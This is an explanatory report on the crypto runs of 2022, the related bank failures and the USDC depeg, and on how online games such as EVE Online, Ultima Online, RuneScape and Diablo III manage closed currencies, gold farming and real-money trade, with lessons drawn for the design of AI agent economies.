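Much of the demand for UST came from Anchor, a lending service on Terra that paid depositors 19.5% a year. Borrowers' interest did not cover this, and by April 2022 the subsidy needed to fill the gap had reached $6 million a day. On 7 May, two large addresses withdrew 375 million UST from Anchor, and other large holders followed. Late on 9 May, LUNA's total value fell to that of the UST it was supposed to support. Withdrawals sped up, and UST dropped to 75 cents. By the end of 13 May it was below 20 cents, and the Terra ecosystem, once valued at $50 billion,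 was almost worthless.

Anyone could watch the withdrawals on the blockchain, which made the run faster. Even so, large and experienced investors left first, while some small ones bought UST on 9 and 10 May, apparently hoping for a recovery. An earlier scare may have misled them. UST had also lost its peg in May 2021, when the supply was much smaller, and Terra's developer and a trading firm restored it by buying UST without telling the market. Liu and colleagues think investors took the recovery as a sign that the mechanism was sound. An agent currency could likewise pass a trial period because of undisclosed support rather than a sound design.

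### From Terra to FTX

The next firms to fail were platforms that took customers' crypto, promised interest and let them withdraw at any time, while lending it out or investing it. For each platform, the table gives the largest run documented in bankruptcy filings, as estimated in the Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023).

| Platform | Run | Withdrawn | Share of customers' money | Bankruptcy | Customers owed money |
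|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 9–20 May | $1.48 billion | 20% | 13 July 2022 | 542,000 |
| Voyager Digital | 12 June–2 July | $1.25 billion | 39% | 5 July 2022 | 976,000 |
| FTX | 6–11 November | $7.81 billion | 37% | 11 November 2022 | 1,869,000 |
| BlockFi | 9–16 November | $0.17 billion | 12% | 28 November 2022 | 600,000 |
| Genesis | 7–15 November | $1.10 billion | 21% | 19 January 2023 | 341,000 |

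Celsius had put about $935 million into TerraUSD and Anchor. The hedge fund Three Arrows Capital also lost money on Terra, and it had borrowed from four of these platforms: $2.4 billion from Genesis, $1 billion from BlockFi, about $680 million from Voyager and $75 million from Celsius. When Three Arrows failed, its lenders had to find new funding. Celsius stopped withdrawals on 12 June, and the run on Voyager began the same day.

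FTX, a large crypto exchange, then tried to rescue other firms. It invested in BlockFi, and its affiliate Alameda gave Voyager a credit line, but Voyager still failed. These rescues tied BlockFi to FTX, and when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, BlockFi stopped withdrawals the same day. Trouble often spreads through shared lenders in this way, but here nearly all the lenders were on the crypto side of the boundary.

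The link from Terra to FTX is less certain. Liu and colleagues write that Terra's crash ultimately contributed to FTX's fall, but the Chicago Fed treats FTX as a separate shock. US authorities also charged FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with several kinds of fraud. A year of falling prices probably exposed problems at FTX that Terra had not caused.

### What reached markets and households

*Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023), a Bank for International Settlements paper, puts the fall in crypto values at over $450 billion after Terra's collapse and another $200 billion after FTX's. It found at best a weak relationship between how many people in a country used crypto apps and whether that country had a worse stock market or tighter financial conditions in the week after each shock.

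The test compares countries, so it cannot detect a shock that lowered share prices everywhere by the same amount, and a week is too short to show a bank failing slowly. Cornelli and colleagues published on 20 February 2023, sixteen days before the first crypto-focused bank announced that it would close.

Households did lose money. In a simulation by Cornelli and colleagues, people bought $100 of bitcoin in the month they first downloaded a crypto app and every month after that. By December 2022, the median investor had put in $900 and lost $431. Owners of the largest bitcoin wallets cut their holdings in the days after each shock, while small holders bought more. The five bankrupt platforms owed money to about 4.3 million customers, although some people will have used more than one platform.

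Some of the money moved around within crypto. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026), a study of Austrian crypto firms, finds that institutions' bitcoin deposits and withdrawals both jumped after 11 May 2022. There was no general flight into stablecoins.

### The banks at the border

Crypto firms need dollars to pay customers and staff, and in the United States many of them kept those dollars at two banks, Silvergate and Signature.

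After FTX failed, crypto customers of the bank Silvergate withdrew their cash. Silvergate (2023) reported that these customers' deposits fell from $11.9 billion at the end of September 2022 to $3.8 billion at the end of December. Its "SEN Leverage" loans, part of its services for the crypto industry, had no losses, but it lost $718 million when it sold $5.2 billion of bonds and other debt securities to raise cash. In March 2023 the bank suffered another large outflow, and on 8 March its owner announced that the bank would close.

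Silvergate's loss required both withdrawals by its crypto clients and a rise in interest rates. When rates rise, older bonds lose value because new ones pay more. For example, a five-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $87 per $100 of face value once similar new bonds pay 4.5%. A bank that keeps the bond to maturity still gets the full $100, but one whose depositors leave may have to sell it for $87. Silvergate had to sell bonds at reduced prices to cover its crypto clients' withdrawals. If interest rates had been stable, the same withdrawals would have done much less harm.

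Signature was a much larger bank, with $88.6 billion in deposits at the end of 2022. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, reports in *FDIC's Supervision of Signature Bank* (2023) that the bank's crypto-related deposits fell from $28.7 billion to $17.8 billion that year, partly because Signature had decided to reduce them. This fall made up 62% of its total deposit outflow. Signature survived it, but on 10 March 2023, after Silvergate's announcement and during the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), customers asked to withdraw 20% of its deposits. Signature did not have enough cash, and New York's regulator closed it two days later.

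The FDIC calls poor management the root cause of Signature Bank's failure and blames the bank's heavy reliance on uninsured deposits. It also found that Signature had failed to understand the risk of its association with crypto. Deposits from FTX and related companies were only 0.1% of the total, a figure Signature publicised in November 2022 to calm investors, but its share price had followed bad news from the crypto industry all year. A bank can therefore suffer from an agent economy's collapse if customers merely think it is exposed.

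SVB had little to do with crypto's collapse. Its depositors were mostly young technology companies backed by the same network of venture capitalists. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities, and the Federal Reserve (2023) found that this set off the run. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day.

| Bank | Role of crypto clients | Role of bond losses | Estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund |
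|---|---|---|---|
| Silvergate | Withdrew $8.1 billion in three months | $718 million, realised to pay them | None |
| Signature | Withdrew $10.9 billion in 2022 and hurt the bank's reputation | Not among the FDIC's main causes | $2.4 billion |
| SVB | Minor | $1.8 billion, which started the run | $16.1 billion |

The insurance cost figures come from testimony by the FDIC's chairman, which Compliance Alliance republished. Of the $18.5 billion total, $15.8 billion went to protecting depositors with balances above the insured limit, and the law required the FDIC to recover that sum through special assessments. Crypto's share of the total would be about 13% even if it were responsible for the entire cost of Signature's failure.

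### When a bank's failure broke a stablecoin

One of SVB's depositors was Circle, the issuer of USDC, the stablecoin that agents now use for almost all x402 payments. According to *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025), a Federal Reserve research note, Circle announced on the evening of Friday 10 March that it could not withdraw $3.3 billion from SVB, about 8% of USDC's reserves, and the token fell as low as 86 cents. Even if Circle had lost the whole deposit, each USDC would still have had about 92 cents behind it, so some holders sold for less than that to get out at once.

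Circle had stopped redeeming USDC for dollars because banks were closed for the weekend. Closing a bank stops withdrawals, but USDC holders could still sell to one another, and hourly trading reached nearly $2 billion.

The trouble then spread to Dai, another stablecoin, although its issuer had no money at SVB. To keep Dai's price steady, the issuer had set up a smart contract that swapped USDC for Dai one for one, up to 950 million a day. Traders used it to unload USDC at full value, and it reached its limit on both Friday and Saturday. While the swap was open, the two prices fell together. After it hit the limit on Saturday, USDC fell further than Dai, and the prices converged again when the swap reopened. The cap insulated Dai, but only after traders had swapped in about 950 million weakened USDC each day.

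The issuer's members voted within about two hours to cut the limit to 250 million and add a 1% fee. Their rules delayed the change by 48 hours, so it took effect on Monday, when most of the trouble was over. Meanwhile, traders used similar swaps to exchange cheap Dai for two smaller stablecoins, USDP and GUSD, which fell to about 91 and 96 cents. A similar delay could make an emergency control on an agent economy's gates take effect too late, even if it were approved quickly.

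The US government ended the crisis on Sunday evening by guaranteeing all deposits at SVB. USDC recovered, and Circle redeemed $3.8 billion of tokens between Monday and Wednesday. Du and colleagues think that without the guarantee, redemptions might have forced Circle to sell US government debt during a banking crisis. The trouble would then have spread from a bank to crypto and back into the financial system.

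### Why the damage was limited

One explanation for the limited damage is that the crypto market was small. If so, later crashes should do more harm as the market grows, even if its links with banks stay the same. The comparison between countries can't show whether this is right, because crypto use was low nearly everywhere. A country with 1,500 active users per 100,000 people, or 1.5% of its population, was among the heavier users.

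Another possible explanation for the containment is that few banks had links with crypto. This fits the fact that Silvergate, the first bank to close, depended on crypto clients. But Silvergate also had weak management, and nearly all its deposits were uninsured. A fair test would compare banks with similar uninsured deposits and bond losses but different shares of deposits from crypto clients. The result would be unreliable, though, because there were only two prominent crypto banks.

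Regulators may also deserve credit for keeping banks out of crypto, but they did not keep Silvergate out. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Supervision of Silvergate Bank* (2023) found that supervisors had considered making the bank apply for approval when it turned to crypto, but decided against it because taking cash deposits and making loans looked like traditional banking. Records of other banks that wanted to enter and were refused would show whether supervision kept them out or whether most banks were not interested.

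The effects of luck and rescue are harder to separate. SVB failed on a Friday, which gave officials a weekend to act while Circle was not redeeming tokens. If it had failed on a Monday, Circle might have had to meet redemptions for days before any guarantee of SVB's deposits. Researchers could estimate how much the timing mattered by simulating Circle's reserves with the failure on different days. Higher interest rates, by contrast, were bad luck because they made Silvergate's forced sales much more expensive.

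The best supported of these explanations for 2022 is that crypto had few links to traditional finance. The government's guarantee probably mattered most in March 2023. Cornelli and colleagues warned that the effect could have been much larger if crypto had been more intertwined with traditional finance.

### How the links have changed by 2026

Crypto is now more intertwined with traditional finance, at least through stablecoins. *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, put the value of dollar stablecoins at about $308 billion, up 30% since April 2025. By comparison, the reserves of USDC, one of those stablecoins, were about $41 billion in March 2023.

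Soon after SVB failed, Circle moved more than 90% of its cash to the world's most systemically important banks, which makes an exact repeat unlikely. About 86% of USDC's reserves are now in a dedicated fund, and 69% of that fund consists of repos, which are short-term loans secured by assets such as government debt. By late 2025, 77% of the fund's repos went through a clearing house where the final borrowers are generally firms that need funding, such as hedge funds. In a run, Circle could raise cash by not renewing those loans. Hedge funds would then have to borrow elsewhere or sell assets, so a loss of confidence in USDC could affect the market for government debt even if Circle sold nothing.

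Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, has a different weakness. In December 2025, nearly 24% of its reserves were in corporate bonds, gold, bitcoin, secured loans and other investments, some of which could lose value just when holders want their money back.

Where tokens are held also matters. Ahmed and Bhattacharya (2026) found in *Mapping Stablecoin Supply* that exchanges hold $76 billion of stablecoins, nearly 30% of those backed by reserves. In the March 2023 run, exchanges held 15% of USDC but accounted for 40% of the outflow, so a token on an exchange was almost four times as likely to leave as one held elsewhere. Exchanges know who their customers are and can freeze accounts, which helps against theft but does not stop a run by honest customers.

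Recent stress has been milder than a run. According to EconoTimes' *Stablecoin Market Totals About $290 Billion as Tether USDt Loses $6.6 Billion* (2026), USDT's total value fell by $6.6 billion over the 60 days to 7 November 2026. That was more than twice the $3.2 billion decline after FTX's collapse, but only about 2% of the stablecoin market. An issuer that can pay out $6.6 billion over two months might still struggle to pay out the same amount in a weekend.

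## How do online games run a closed currency?

Online games run a closed currency by controlling how players get money, how they lose it and what they can trade, and by refusing to buy the currency back for cash. Game companies therefore don't face a run like the one on Terra, but the economy inside a game can still break down. In Ultima Online, an early online fantasy game, a bug let players copy gold until it was almost worthless.

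The economist Edward Castronova was one of the first to measure a game economy. He compiled statistics on production, income, inflation and currency exchange for Norrath, the world of EverQuest. Slate reported his estimates that an average character earned 319 platinum pieces an hour, worth $3.42, and that output per head was higher than India's or China's. The dollar figures depended on the rate at which players sold platinum for ordinary money. Few people traded in that market, so players could not all have sold their platinum at that rate.

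### Creating and destroying money

A source, which game designers often call a faucet, is a rule that creates money, and a sink is a rule that destroys it. If a player kills a monster and finds 10 coins, those coins are new. If she then pays a computer-run shop 4 coins to repair her armour, those 4 disappear. Buying a sword from another player only moves coins between players. Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2010) explains, for example, that a miner in the space game EVE Online who sells ore to another player adds no money to the game.

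*Virtual Economies* (2014), a textbook for game designers by Lehdonvirta and Castronova, lists the main currency sinks, including shop purchases, transaction taxes, property taxes and maintenance fees (reprinted in Rempel's *Macroeconomic Conceptualization in EVE Online*, 2020). According to Buteau's notes on the book, the most effective sinks are often the least popular because players dislike losing money. Gaia Online tried a voluntary sink, in which its developers offered to give $250 to charity if players threw away 15 trillion gold (Stephens and Exton, *Measuring Inflation within Virtual Economies using Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

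The accounting is simple:

Change in the money stock = money created − money destroyed

Suppose a game has 1 billion coins, and each month its sources create 60 million and its sinks destroy 40 million. The stock grows by 20 million a month, or 240 million (24%) in the first year. If the monthly amounts stay the same, growth in the second year is about 19%, because the stock is larger.

The effect of 24% more coins on prices depends on how often players spend each coin and how many goods they trade. The number of coins, multiplied by how often each one changes hands, equals the average price multiplied by the quantity of goods sold. If players spend each coin as often as before and trade the same quantity of goods, prices rise 24%. If they spend each coin as often as before but trade 24% more goods, prices stay the same. If they trade 10% more goods and spend each coin 5% less often, prices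 rise about 7%, because 1.24 × 0.95 ÷ 1.10 = 1.07.

Inflation can therefore lag behind the money that causes it. Players may save their coins for months and then all spend them when the designers add something worth buying. Prices can also rise quickly. Castronova and colleagues studied 314 million transactions in EverQuest II and found that prices on one server rose more than 50% in five months. USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?* attributes this to an influx of money and changes in the number of players.

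### Fixed prices and bound items

Computer-run shops can keep the price of an ordinary item within limits. If a shop will buy any amount of ore for 8 coins a unit and sell any amount for 12, no player needs to accept less than 8 from another player or pay more than 12. But the company gives up some control over the money supply, since the shop creates 8 coins whenever it buys a unit and destroys 12 whenever it sells one.

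Game Developer argues that such limits protect new players from inflation if they cover all the important goods a beginner needs. Experienced players are less protected because the shops don't sell the rare items they want.

Many games also bind certain items to one player. In World of Warcraft, a player who picks up or puts on a "soulbound" item can use it but generally can't sell it or give it away. Without binding, a good sword could pass from player to player for years, and fewer people would need to find or make a new one. Binding also makes it harder to sell items for dollars, because the seller can't deliver them. Some games restrict trade more broadly. RuneScape, for example, blocked most one-sided trades between players for a time.

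An agent economy could use the same method, for example by giving each agent computing time that only it can use. This would limit speculation, but it would also prevent agents from transferring spare computing time to those that need it, and such transfers are much of the point of having a market.

### EVE Online's published accounts

EVE Online, which opened in 2003, is unusually well documented. Players manufacture every ship, space station and weapon and sell them to one another for a currency called ISK (Clarkson, 2026, *How a virtual space battle lost gamers £400,000*). In 2007 the game's developer, CCP Games (now Fenris Creations), hired an economist, Eyjólfur Guðmundsson. He argued in CCP Games' *EVE Online Appoints In-World Economist* that giving all players the same economic data would help keep the economy stable. He later told Rock Paper Shotgun (*Money Talks*) that he mostly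 observed the economy and took problems to the game's designers, rather like a central bank dealing with a government. In 2025 the company hired another economist from Iceland's central bank, but The Nosy Gamer's *CCP Games Hires An Economist For EVE Frontier* (2025) confirmed that he works only on a separate blockchain game.

EVE's developer still publishes monthly reports and the data behind them, which lets players check its figures. A chart in the November 2025 report appeared to show that the money stock had fallen 4%. The Nosy Gamer (2025), a blog about the game, reported that the total in the data file was 2,614.5 trillion ISK, not the 2,379.4 trillion in the chart, so the stock had actually grown 5.5%. An operator who relied on the chart might have created more money when there was already plenty.

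Prices in EVE Online have fallen recently despite more money entering the game. EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for February shows that prices fell over a year by about 52% for minerals, 21% for ships and 13% for ship equipment. The March report (2026) shows every price index still falling, although sources created 17% more ISK than the month before. ISK was also changing hands less often, and The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026) suggests that players were mining more, which would make minerals and the ships built from them cheaper.

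Rempel looked for a longer-term relationship between the money stock and prices using 97 months of data up to March 2020. Over the whole period, a 1% larger money stock was associated with prices about 0.19% lower. After November 2016, when the developer introduced a free version of the game, it was associated with prices about 0.39% higher. He explains the earlier period by arguing that new content kept making production more efficient. However, he assumed that ISK changed hands at a constant rate, although his own estimates show that rate declining. His estimates of the effect of money are less reliable than his evidence that output affects prices.

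EVE's accounts are simpler than a country's because it has no real banking system. Commercial banks create money when they lend, but EVE players have no way to enforce a debt. One player set up an "EVE Intergalactic Bank" and swindled depositors out of ISK worth about $170,000, according to Rempel. Without much lending, defaults are unlikely to spread as they did from Three Arrows to its lenders. If agents could enforce loans with smart contracts, that protection would disappear, and their IOUs might circulate as money that the operator had not created.

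### How PLEX lets value in

Players can't buy ISK directly from EVE's developer, but they can buy an item called PLEX and sell it to other players for ISK. The developer sells 20,000 PLEX for $650, or 3.25 cents each, according to PC Gamer's *Eve Online players destroyed 1,142,260,784,813,930 ISK worth of ships in 2025*. The Nosy Gamer's *A Quick Look At EVE Online's Global PLEX Market* (2025) reports that the price of one PLEX fell from 6 million ISK in July 2025, when the developer combined the regional PLEX markets into one, to about 5 million in November.

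Suppose Dana pays $16.25 for 500 PLEX at the bulk rate and sells them to Erik for 2.5 billion ISK. Erik then uses them to pay for a month of play, which removes them from the game. Dana has turned dollars into ISK, Erik has avoided a subscription fee, and the developer keeps the $16.25. The trade creates no ISK, because Dana's 2.5 billion came from Erik. By contrast, a shop that sold newly created coins for dollars would be a source of new currency.

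Players have no official way to convert ISK or PLEX into cash. The developer doesn't buy them back, and it forbids players to sell ISK for cash. Some do so anyway, including a well-known streamer in 2026 (The Nosy Gamer, *Flying Solo In EVE*, 2026). In *War Spikes in the Eve Online Universe* (2014), the economist Yanis Varoufakis concluded that the economy's growth depends on how much people enjoy the game, since that determines how much money and time they put in.

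In the ECB's terms, PLEX makes ISK a one-way currency rather than a fully closed one. But a little value still leaves the game, which this description misses. Erik has saved real money by playing, though he can't save more than he would have spent on the game.

World of Warcraft has a similar arrangement. In 2012 the ECB used the game's gold as its example of a closed currency, but the developer, Blizzard, has since introduced the WoW Token. One player buys a Token with ordinary money and sells it to another for gold, and the buyer can exchange it for game time or credit in Blizzard's online shop. Shop credit lets slightly more value leave the game than game time does, because players can spend it on other Blizzard games. Blizzard's system sets the Token's gold price according to supply and demand, while EVE players set the price of PLEX. Players can't resell Tokens they bought with gold,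 which stops them from hoarding those Tokens to sell at a profit.

One-way sales limit the damage a crash can do outside the game. PC Gamer estimates that players destroyed about $6.2 million worth of ships in 2025, based on the cost of buying that much ISK through PLEX. The owners could not have officially sold the ships for that amount, and the developer owed them nothing, so it didn't need reserves to repay them. It had already received the money from any PLEX sales, though it could still lose future income if players became discouraged and left.

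### How Ultima Online lost control of its gold

Ultima Online's designers lost control of the money supply within months of the game's launch in 1997. Simpson (1999), in *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online*, describes a bug that let players clone gold and spell ingredients. The programmers found it quickly but took a long time to fix it. The game had about 100,000 players, who shared such tricks on fan websites, and often only one programmer understood the code well enough to repair it. By some estimates, gold inflated by a factor of hundreds of thousands, or even millions. Players resorted to barter and charity.

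Fixing the bug stopped the copying but left the copied gold in circulation. The designers thought players would not accept a tax, so they tried to remove the gold by selling luxuries. Computer-run shops offered special blue armour, but players who made armour for a living complained of unfair competition. An auction of red hair dye worked better. People queued for hours and paid a lot of gold, but guards had to stop fights in the queue and the event took too much staff time to repeat. The designers never removed most of the excess gold. Worlds that opened after the fix did not have it, and many players moved to them.

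The damage was limited because players needed little that only gold could buy. Agents that used credits to schedule hospital operations couldn't wait or start again in a new world. They might also find and exploit a bug much faster than people sharing tips on websites.

To prevent inflation, Ultima Online's designers fixed the total amount of raw materials in the game. When a sword broke, its metal returned to a common pool, which the game used to create new monsters and treasure. But players hoarded items, and one kept more than 10,000 identical shirts at home. The pool emptied, leaving too little for new monsters and treasure, and the world became boring. Adding more materials only gave players more to hoard, so the designers abandoned the fixed total and created new materials at a roughly constant rate.

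A fixed stock of agent credits could stop circulating in the same way if agents saved them. Feeding America's nightly redistribution would not solve this, because it returns only the shares food banks have spent.

### Powers an agent economy's operator may lack

A game company controls the database that records all the game's money and goods, so it can reverse a fraudulent trade or delete copied coins. The operator of an agent economy could perhaps return stolen credits, but it couldn't undo a hotel stay or recover computing time that the thief had already used. If the credits were on a public blockchain, the operator might not be able to reverse the payment either.

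Game designers can also control the supply of every good. Simpson notes that players of Ultima Online could not invent new ways of making things, because the designers had to program each one. Agents that write software, however, could offer services nobody had planned for. A game company can create a million swords at almost no cost, so its shops can always sell them at a fixed price. But if the operator of an agent economy promised an hour of computing for 10 credits, it would need enough hardware to meet demand.

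Experiments are easier in a game than in an agent economy, too. Rempel describes one in which researchers gave some players of Top Eleven, a football management game, more starting money than others and followed 575,000 people for 28 days. Businesses that depended on an agent economy would probably object if a rival received extra credits for an experiment. Designers could run some experiments before opening the market. Stephens and Exton, for example, tested a simple game for inflation before any people played it, using AI agents they had trained to craft, buy and sell goods.

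Players also tolerate obstacles that a business would not. The University of Sydney's *Economics for Orcs* (2014) points out that a perfectly efficient game economy would be boring. EVE's players must carry goods between regional markets, and pirates may rob them on the way, which is part of the fun. If an agent economy slowed its users down like that for safety, they would want to trade somewhere else.

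Even a game company can't use all its powers freely, because players can leave. Ultima Online's designers could have deleted gold from every account, but their customers paid $10 a month to enjoy themselves and might have cancelled.

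## What happened when game money was traded for real money?

Players of closed games sold gold to one another for dollars even though the rules forbade it, and by the late 2000s the trade probably supported hundreds of thousands of workers. The developer of RuneScape sharply reduced it by limiting gifts between players, which also hindered honest trade. Three years later the players voted to remove the limits, and the gold sellers came back. The companies behind Diablo III and Second Life officially allowed trade for dollars, so a bug or a failed bank in a virtual world could affect real money.

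### How a gold sale works

Gold farming means playing an online game to earn coins or items to sell for real money. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008) describes a typical sale. A farmer collects coins by killing monsters or mining ore, and a broker advertises them on a website at a stated exchange rate. The buyer pays by credit card or PayPal, then gets a message saying where in the game to meet one of the seller's characters, who hands over the coins. In mid-2008, 5 million RuneScape gold cost about $20.

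The game company's database records only the last step of a sale, in which one character gives another 5 million coins and gets nothing back, so the sale looks the same as a gift to a friend. Refusing to redeem its currency for dollars keeps the company from owing anyone money, but it doesn't prevent these sales, because the buyer supplies the dollars.

Farmers also sold their labour directly. A buyer could pay about $50 and hand over the password to a World of Warcraft character, and a farmer would play it from level 40 to level 60. No coins are transferred within the game, so even a complete ban on gifts would not stop this.

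### How large the trade was

Heeks's best guess for 2008 was that gold farming employed 400,000 people and was worth $500 million a year. He thought the value was unlikely to be below $200 million and could well exceed $1 billion. Nobody had counted the workers, so he averaged other people's estimates, which ranged from 100,000 in China to 1 million worldwide, and assumed that China had 80–85% of the total. He called the evidence for that share a very weak basis for statistics.

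The estimated value varies greatly with the method:

| Starting point | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of Western players | $10 per player × 20 million subscribers | $200 million |
| Official exchange, share of subscription income | 29% × $2.5 billion | $725 million |
| Official exchange, spending per player | $46 × 20 million subscribers | $920 million |
| Workforce | 400,000 × $145 a month × 12, doubled for overheads | $1.4 billion |

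Sony ran the official exchange, Station Exchange, on two EverQuest II servers. It could count every sale there, but people may spend more when a trade is legal and safe. The workforce method depends on the number of workers, which is uncertain. Most of the data came from 2005 and 2006, before the dollar price of game gold fell sharply.

Later figures are higher. Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits* reports more than 400,000 farmers in Asia and a trade worth at least $1 billion a year, though its number of workers is so close to Heeks's that it may not be a separate estimate. Boing Boing's *World Bank* (2011) cites a World Bank study that valued a broader category, which included making virtual objects, at $3 billion in 2009.

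Even at $200 million a year, the forbidden trade in game gold was more than three times as large as the open trade that agents can now take part in, measured by the annual rate of x402 payments on Base. Circular transfers made up more than half of the x402 total.

### RuneScape limits gifts

Jagex, the British company that runs RuneScape, first tried banning accounts. Its *Bots and Real-World Trading Update* reports that in about a week it banned 19,075 accounts run by bots (programs that play automatically) and 2,300 accounts that had bought gold. In 2007 the company removed more than 525 billion farmed gold pieces, worth over £1.3 million, according to BBC News. But a banned farmer could open another free account and start again.

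The trade also harmed people who had never played. In Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A*, co-founder Andrew Gower said many gold sellers paid for their accounts with stolen credit cards. He feared the resulting fines could bankrupt the company.

Jagex therefore decided to block the delivery of the gold. In December 2007, it announced that no player could gain or lose more than 3,000 gold through uneven trades in any 15 minutes (Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes*). A player could still swap an item worth 15,000 gold for one worth 17,000, but could not give someone a million coins. The rule applied immediately to certain accounts, most of them new, and to everyone from January 2008. By then, Jagex had raised the limit to as much as 30,000 gold for paying members who had completed many quests (Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal*).

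At the price Heeks recorded, 3,000 gold was worth about 1.2 cents. Under the 3,000 limit, delivering a $20 order of 5 million gold would take 1,667 intervals of 15 minutes, or more than 17 days of nonstop trading. Under the 30,000 limit, it would take about 42 hours. Jagex had no official exchange between gold and real money, so it could only restrict what happened inside the game. An agent economy with an official exchange could cap conversion instead.

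Jagex also had to close every other way for players to transfer gold. A seller could drop coins on the ground for the buyer to pick up, die while carrying them, or deliberately lose a bet on a duel. Jagex hid valuable dropped items from other players, stopped strangers from taking dead characters' belongings, and capped the bets. It also stopped players from killing and robbing one another in the Wilderness, a dangerous area that many of them loved. To make up for these changes, it introduced a central market, new fighting games and a way for friends to share treasure.

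The rule depended on an official price for every item. If an item's official price was higher than anyone would really pay, a player could swap it for gold in a trade that counted as balanced, which players called junk trading. Gower wasn't worried about this and did not think it allowed gold selling. But Heeks found RuneScape gold still on sale months after the limit took effect, so some sellers had either found a way to deliver it or were taking money for gold they couldn't deliver.

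After a year, Gower wrote that bots, gold selling and card fraud were at "some of the lowest levels I have ever seen", but he gave no figures and was defending an unpopular decision. Revenue did not obviously collapse. RuneScape made £38 million in the year to March 2009, according to MCV's *Edinburgh Interactive*, and chief executive Mark Gerhard said the game was still growing. Gerhard, who posted as "Mod MMG", later wrote in *Mod MMG on RuneScape Micro-Payments* that the company had lost "millions of players" and tens of millions of dollars through its efforts against bots and gold farming. His figures cover all those efforts together, so they don't show how many players left because of the trade limit.

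### Free trade and the bots return

In December 2010 Jagex asked players whether to bring back free trade and the old Wilderness. They cast more than 1.2 million votes in three weeks, 91% of them in favour (Gerhard, in *RuneScape Referendum*). Free trade and the old Wilderness returned on 1 February 2011. Lead designer Mark Ogilvie told the gaming site Massively (2011) that Jagex could now safely lift the limits because it had become faster at closing gold-selling websites and finding the accounts that held the gold.

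This was too optimistic. In October, Jagex described more botting as the "inevitable" result of restoring free trade and admitted that "the war is not going in our favour" in *Update on our ongoing battle against bots*. On 25 October the company released an update designed to disable 98% of the bots. Gerhard recalled in *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions* that 200,000 suspect accounts had been entering the game every day and that 95% of them disappeared overnight. Within a year the bots were as numerous as before, although Jagex was banning them faster.

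Gold selling fell after Jagex imposed the limit and rose after Jagex removed it, which is better evidence that the limit worked than the fall alone would be. But the evidence covers only one game, and most of it comes from Jagex. Throughout this time, Jagex was improving its detection software and the bot makers were improving their programs. Some of the increase in 2011 might have happened even with the limit in place.

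The number of accounts online is a particularly misleading measure of how many people play. Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012) reports that activity fell 60% after the October purge, but a bot that plays all day adds as much to the average number online as 12 people who play for two hours each. If 12,000 people play for two hours a day and 1,500 bots play all day, an average of 1,000 people and 1,500 bots are online. Removing the bots would then cut activity by 60% even if every person kept playing.

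Engadget reports that Jagex gave up $750,000 a month in fees when it banned 150,000 paying accounts for botting. A company that earns money from rule-breakers has a reason to tolerate them, and the operator of an agent economy would have the same reason if it charged a fee on every trade.

Jagex later restored part of the barrier between game money and real money. Its *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* limited trading by new free accounts, where the vast majority of gold farming took place. Established players could still trade freely, but disposable accounts became much less useful to gold farmers.

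### An official substitute

In September 2013 Jagex began selling Bonds, which work much like EVE Online's PLEX. Each cost $5 and paid for 14 days of membership. To resell a Bond they got from another player, players had to pay a tax of 10% of its market value in gold, which removed that gold from the game. *An Important Message from Mod MMG* (2013) argued that gold farmers would lose their customers if people could buy gold legally from other players.

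A week later, the wealth that farmers were bringing into the game had fallen 81% and the number of illicit trades had fallen 61%, according to *Bonds*, a post by RuneScape's executive producer, Mod Pips. One week is a short test, and around the same time Jagex upgraded its software for tracing trades and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Bonds probably helped, but these figures don't show how much of the drop was due to them rather than to the bans.

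The illicit trade in RuneScape gold survived the trade limit, the purge and the Bonds. PC Invasion reports that Jagex later decided to remove the duelling arena because gold sellers were still using it. In a recent British case, prosecutors alleged that a former Jagex developer had broken into the accounts of 68 players, taken 705 billion gold worth about $750,000 and sold it for bitcoin. The court ruled that taking game gold can count as theft, according to Metals Mine's *UK Court Rules Stealing RuneScape Gold Is Criminal Theft*.

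### Diablo III's auction houses

Blizzard tried to bring the whole trade inside its own game. Diablo III (2012), in which players kill monsters to collect better weapons and armour, had one auction house that used game gold and another that used real money. Sellers in the real-money auction house could keep their earnings as credit for Blizzard products or withdraw them through a service such as PayPal.

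Blizzard taxed this trade heavily. It took $1 from each sale of equipment, with prices limited to between $1.25 and $250 (Game Informer's *Blizzard Details Diablo III Auction House Fees* (2012)). For gold and crafting materials, it took 15% of the sale and another 15% if the seller withdrew the money (GameSpot's *Diablo III real-money auction house aiming for June 12*). Someone who sold $10 of gold would keep $8.50 as credit, or about $7.22 after withdrawing it, before PayPal's fee.

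An outside broker could have offered both sides a better price, but the game's former director, Jay Wilson, said the auction houses reduced fraud and effectively ended the grey market that had troubled Diablo II. Buyers may have been willing to pay more for a sale they could trust.

*Diablo III Director Admits Auction House Mistakes* (Biessener, 2013) reports that Wilson also said the auction houses "really hurt the game". Nearly every player used them, about half of them regularly. The fun of Diablo lies in finding good equipment, and players had less reason to hunt for a sword they could buy in seconds. Wilson thought the gold auction house did more damage than the real-money one because far more people used it. Blizzard closed both on 18 March 2014 because, according to Hight in *Diablo III Auction House Update*, they undermined the core of the game.

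This is weak evidence against a convertible agent currency. The main problem was that trading had become too easy, with or without dollars, whereas an agent economy is meant to make trading easy.

In May 2013, after Blizzard raised the amount of gold in a single Diablo III listing from 1 million to 10 million, a coding error returned too much gold to players who cancelled large auctions. PureDiablo's *Blizzard's Official Statement on Diablo 3 Auction House Duping* reports that 415 players exploited the bug. Players spent some of the copied gold on items that they then sold for dollars, according to Game Developer's *Diablo III economy broken by an integer overflow bug*. By contrast, players who copied gold in Ultima Online had no official way to turn it into cash.

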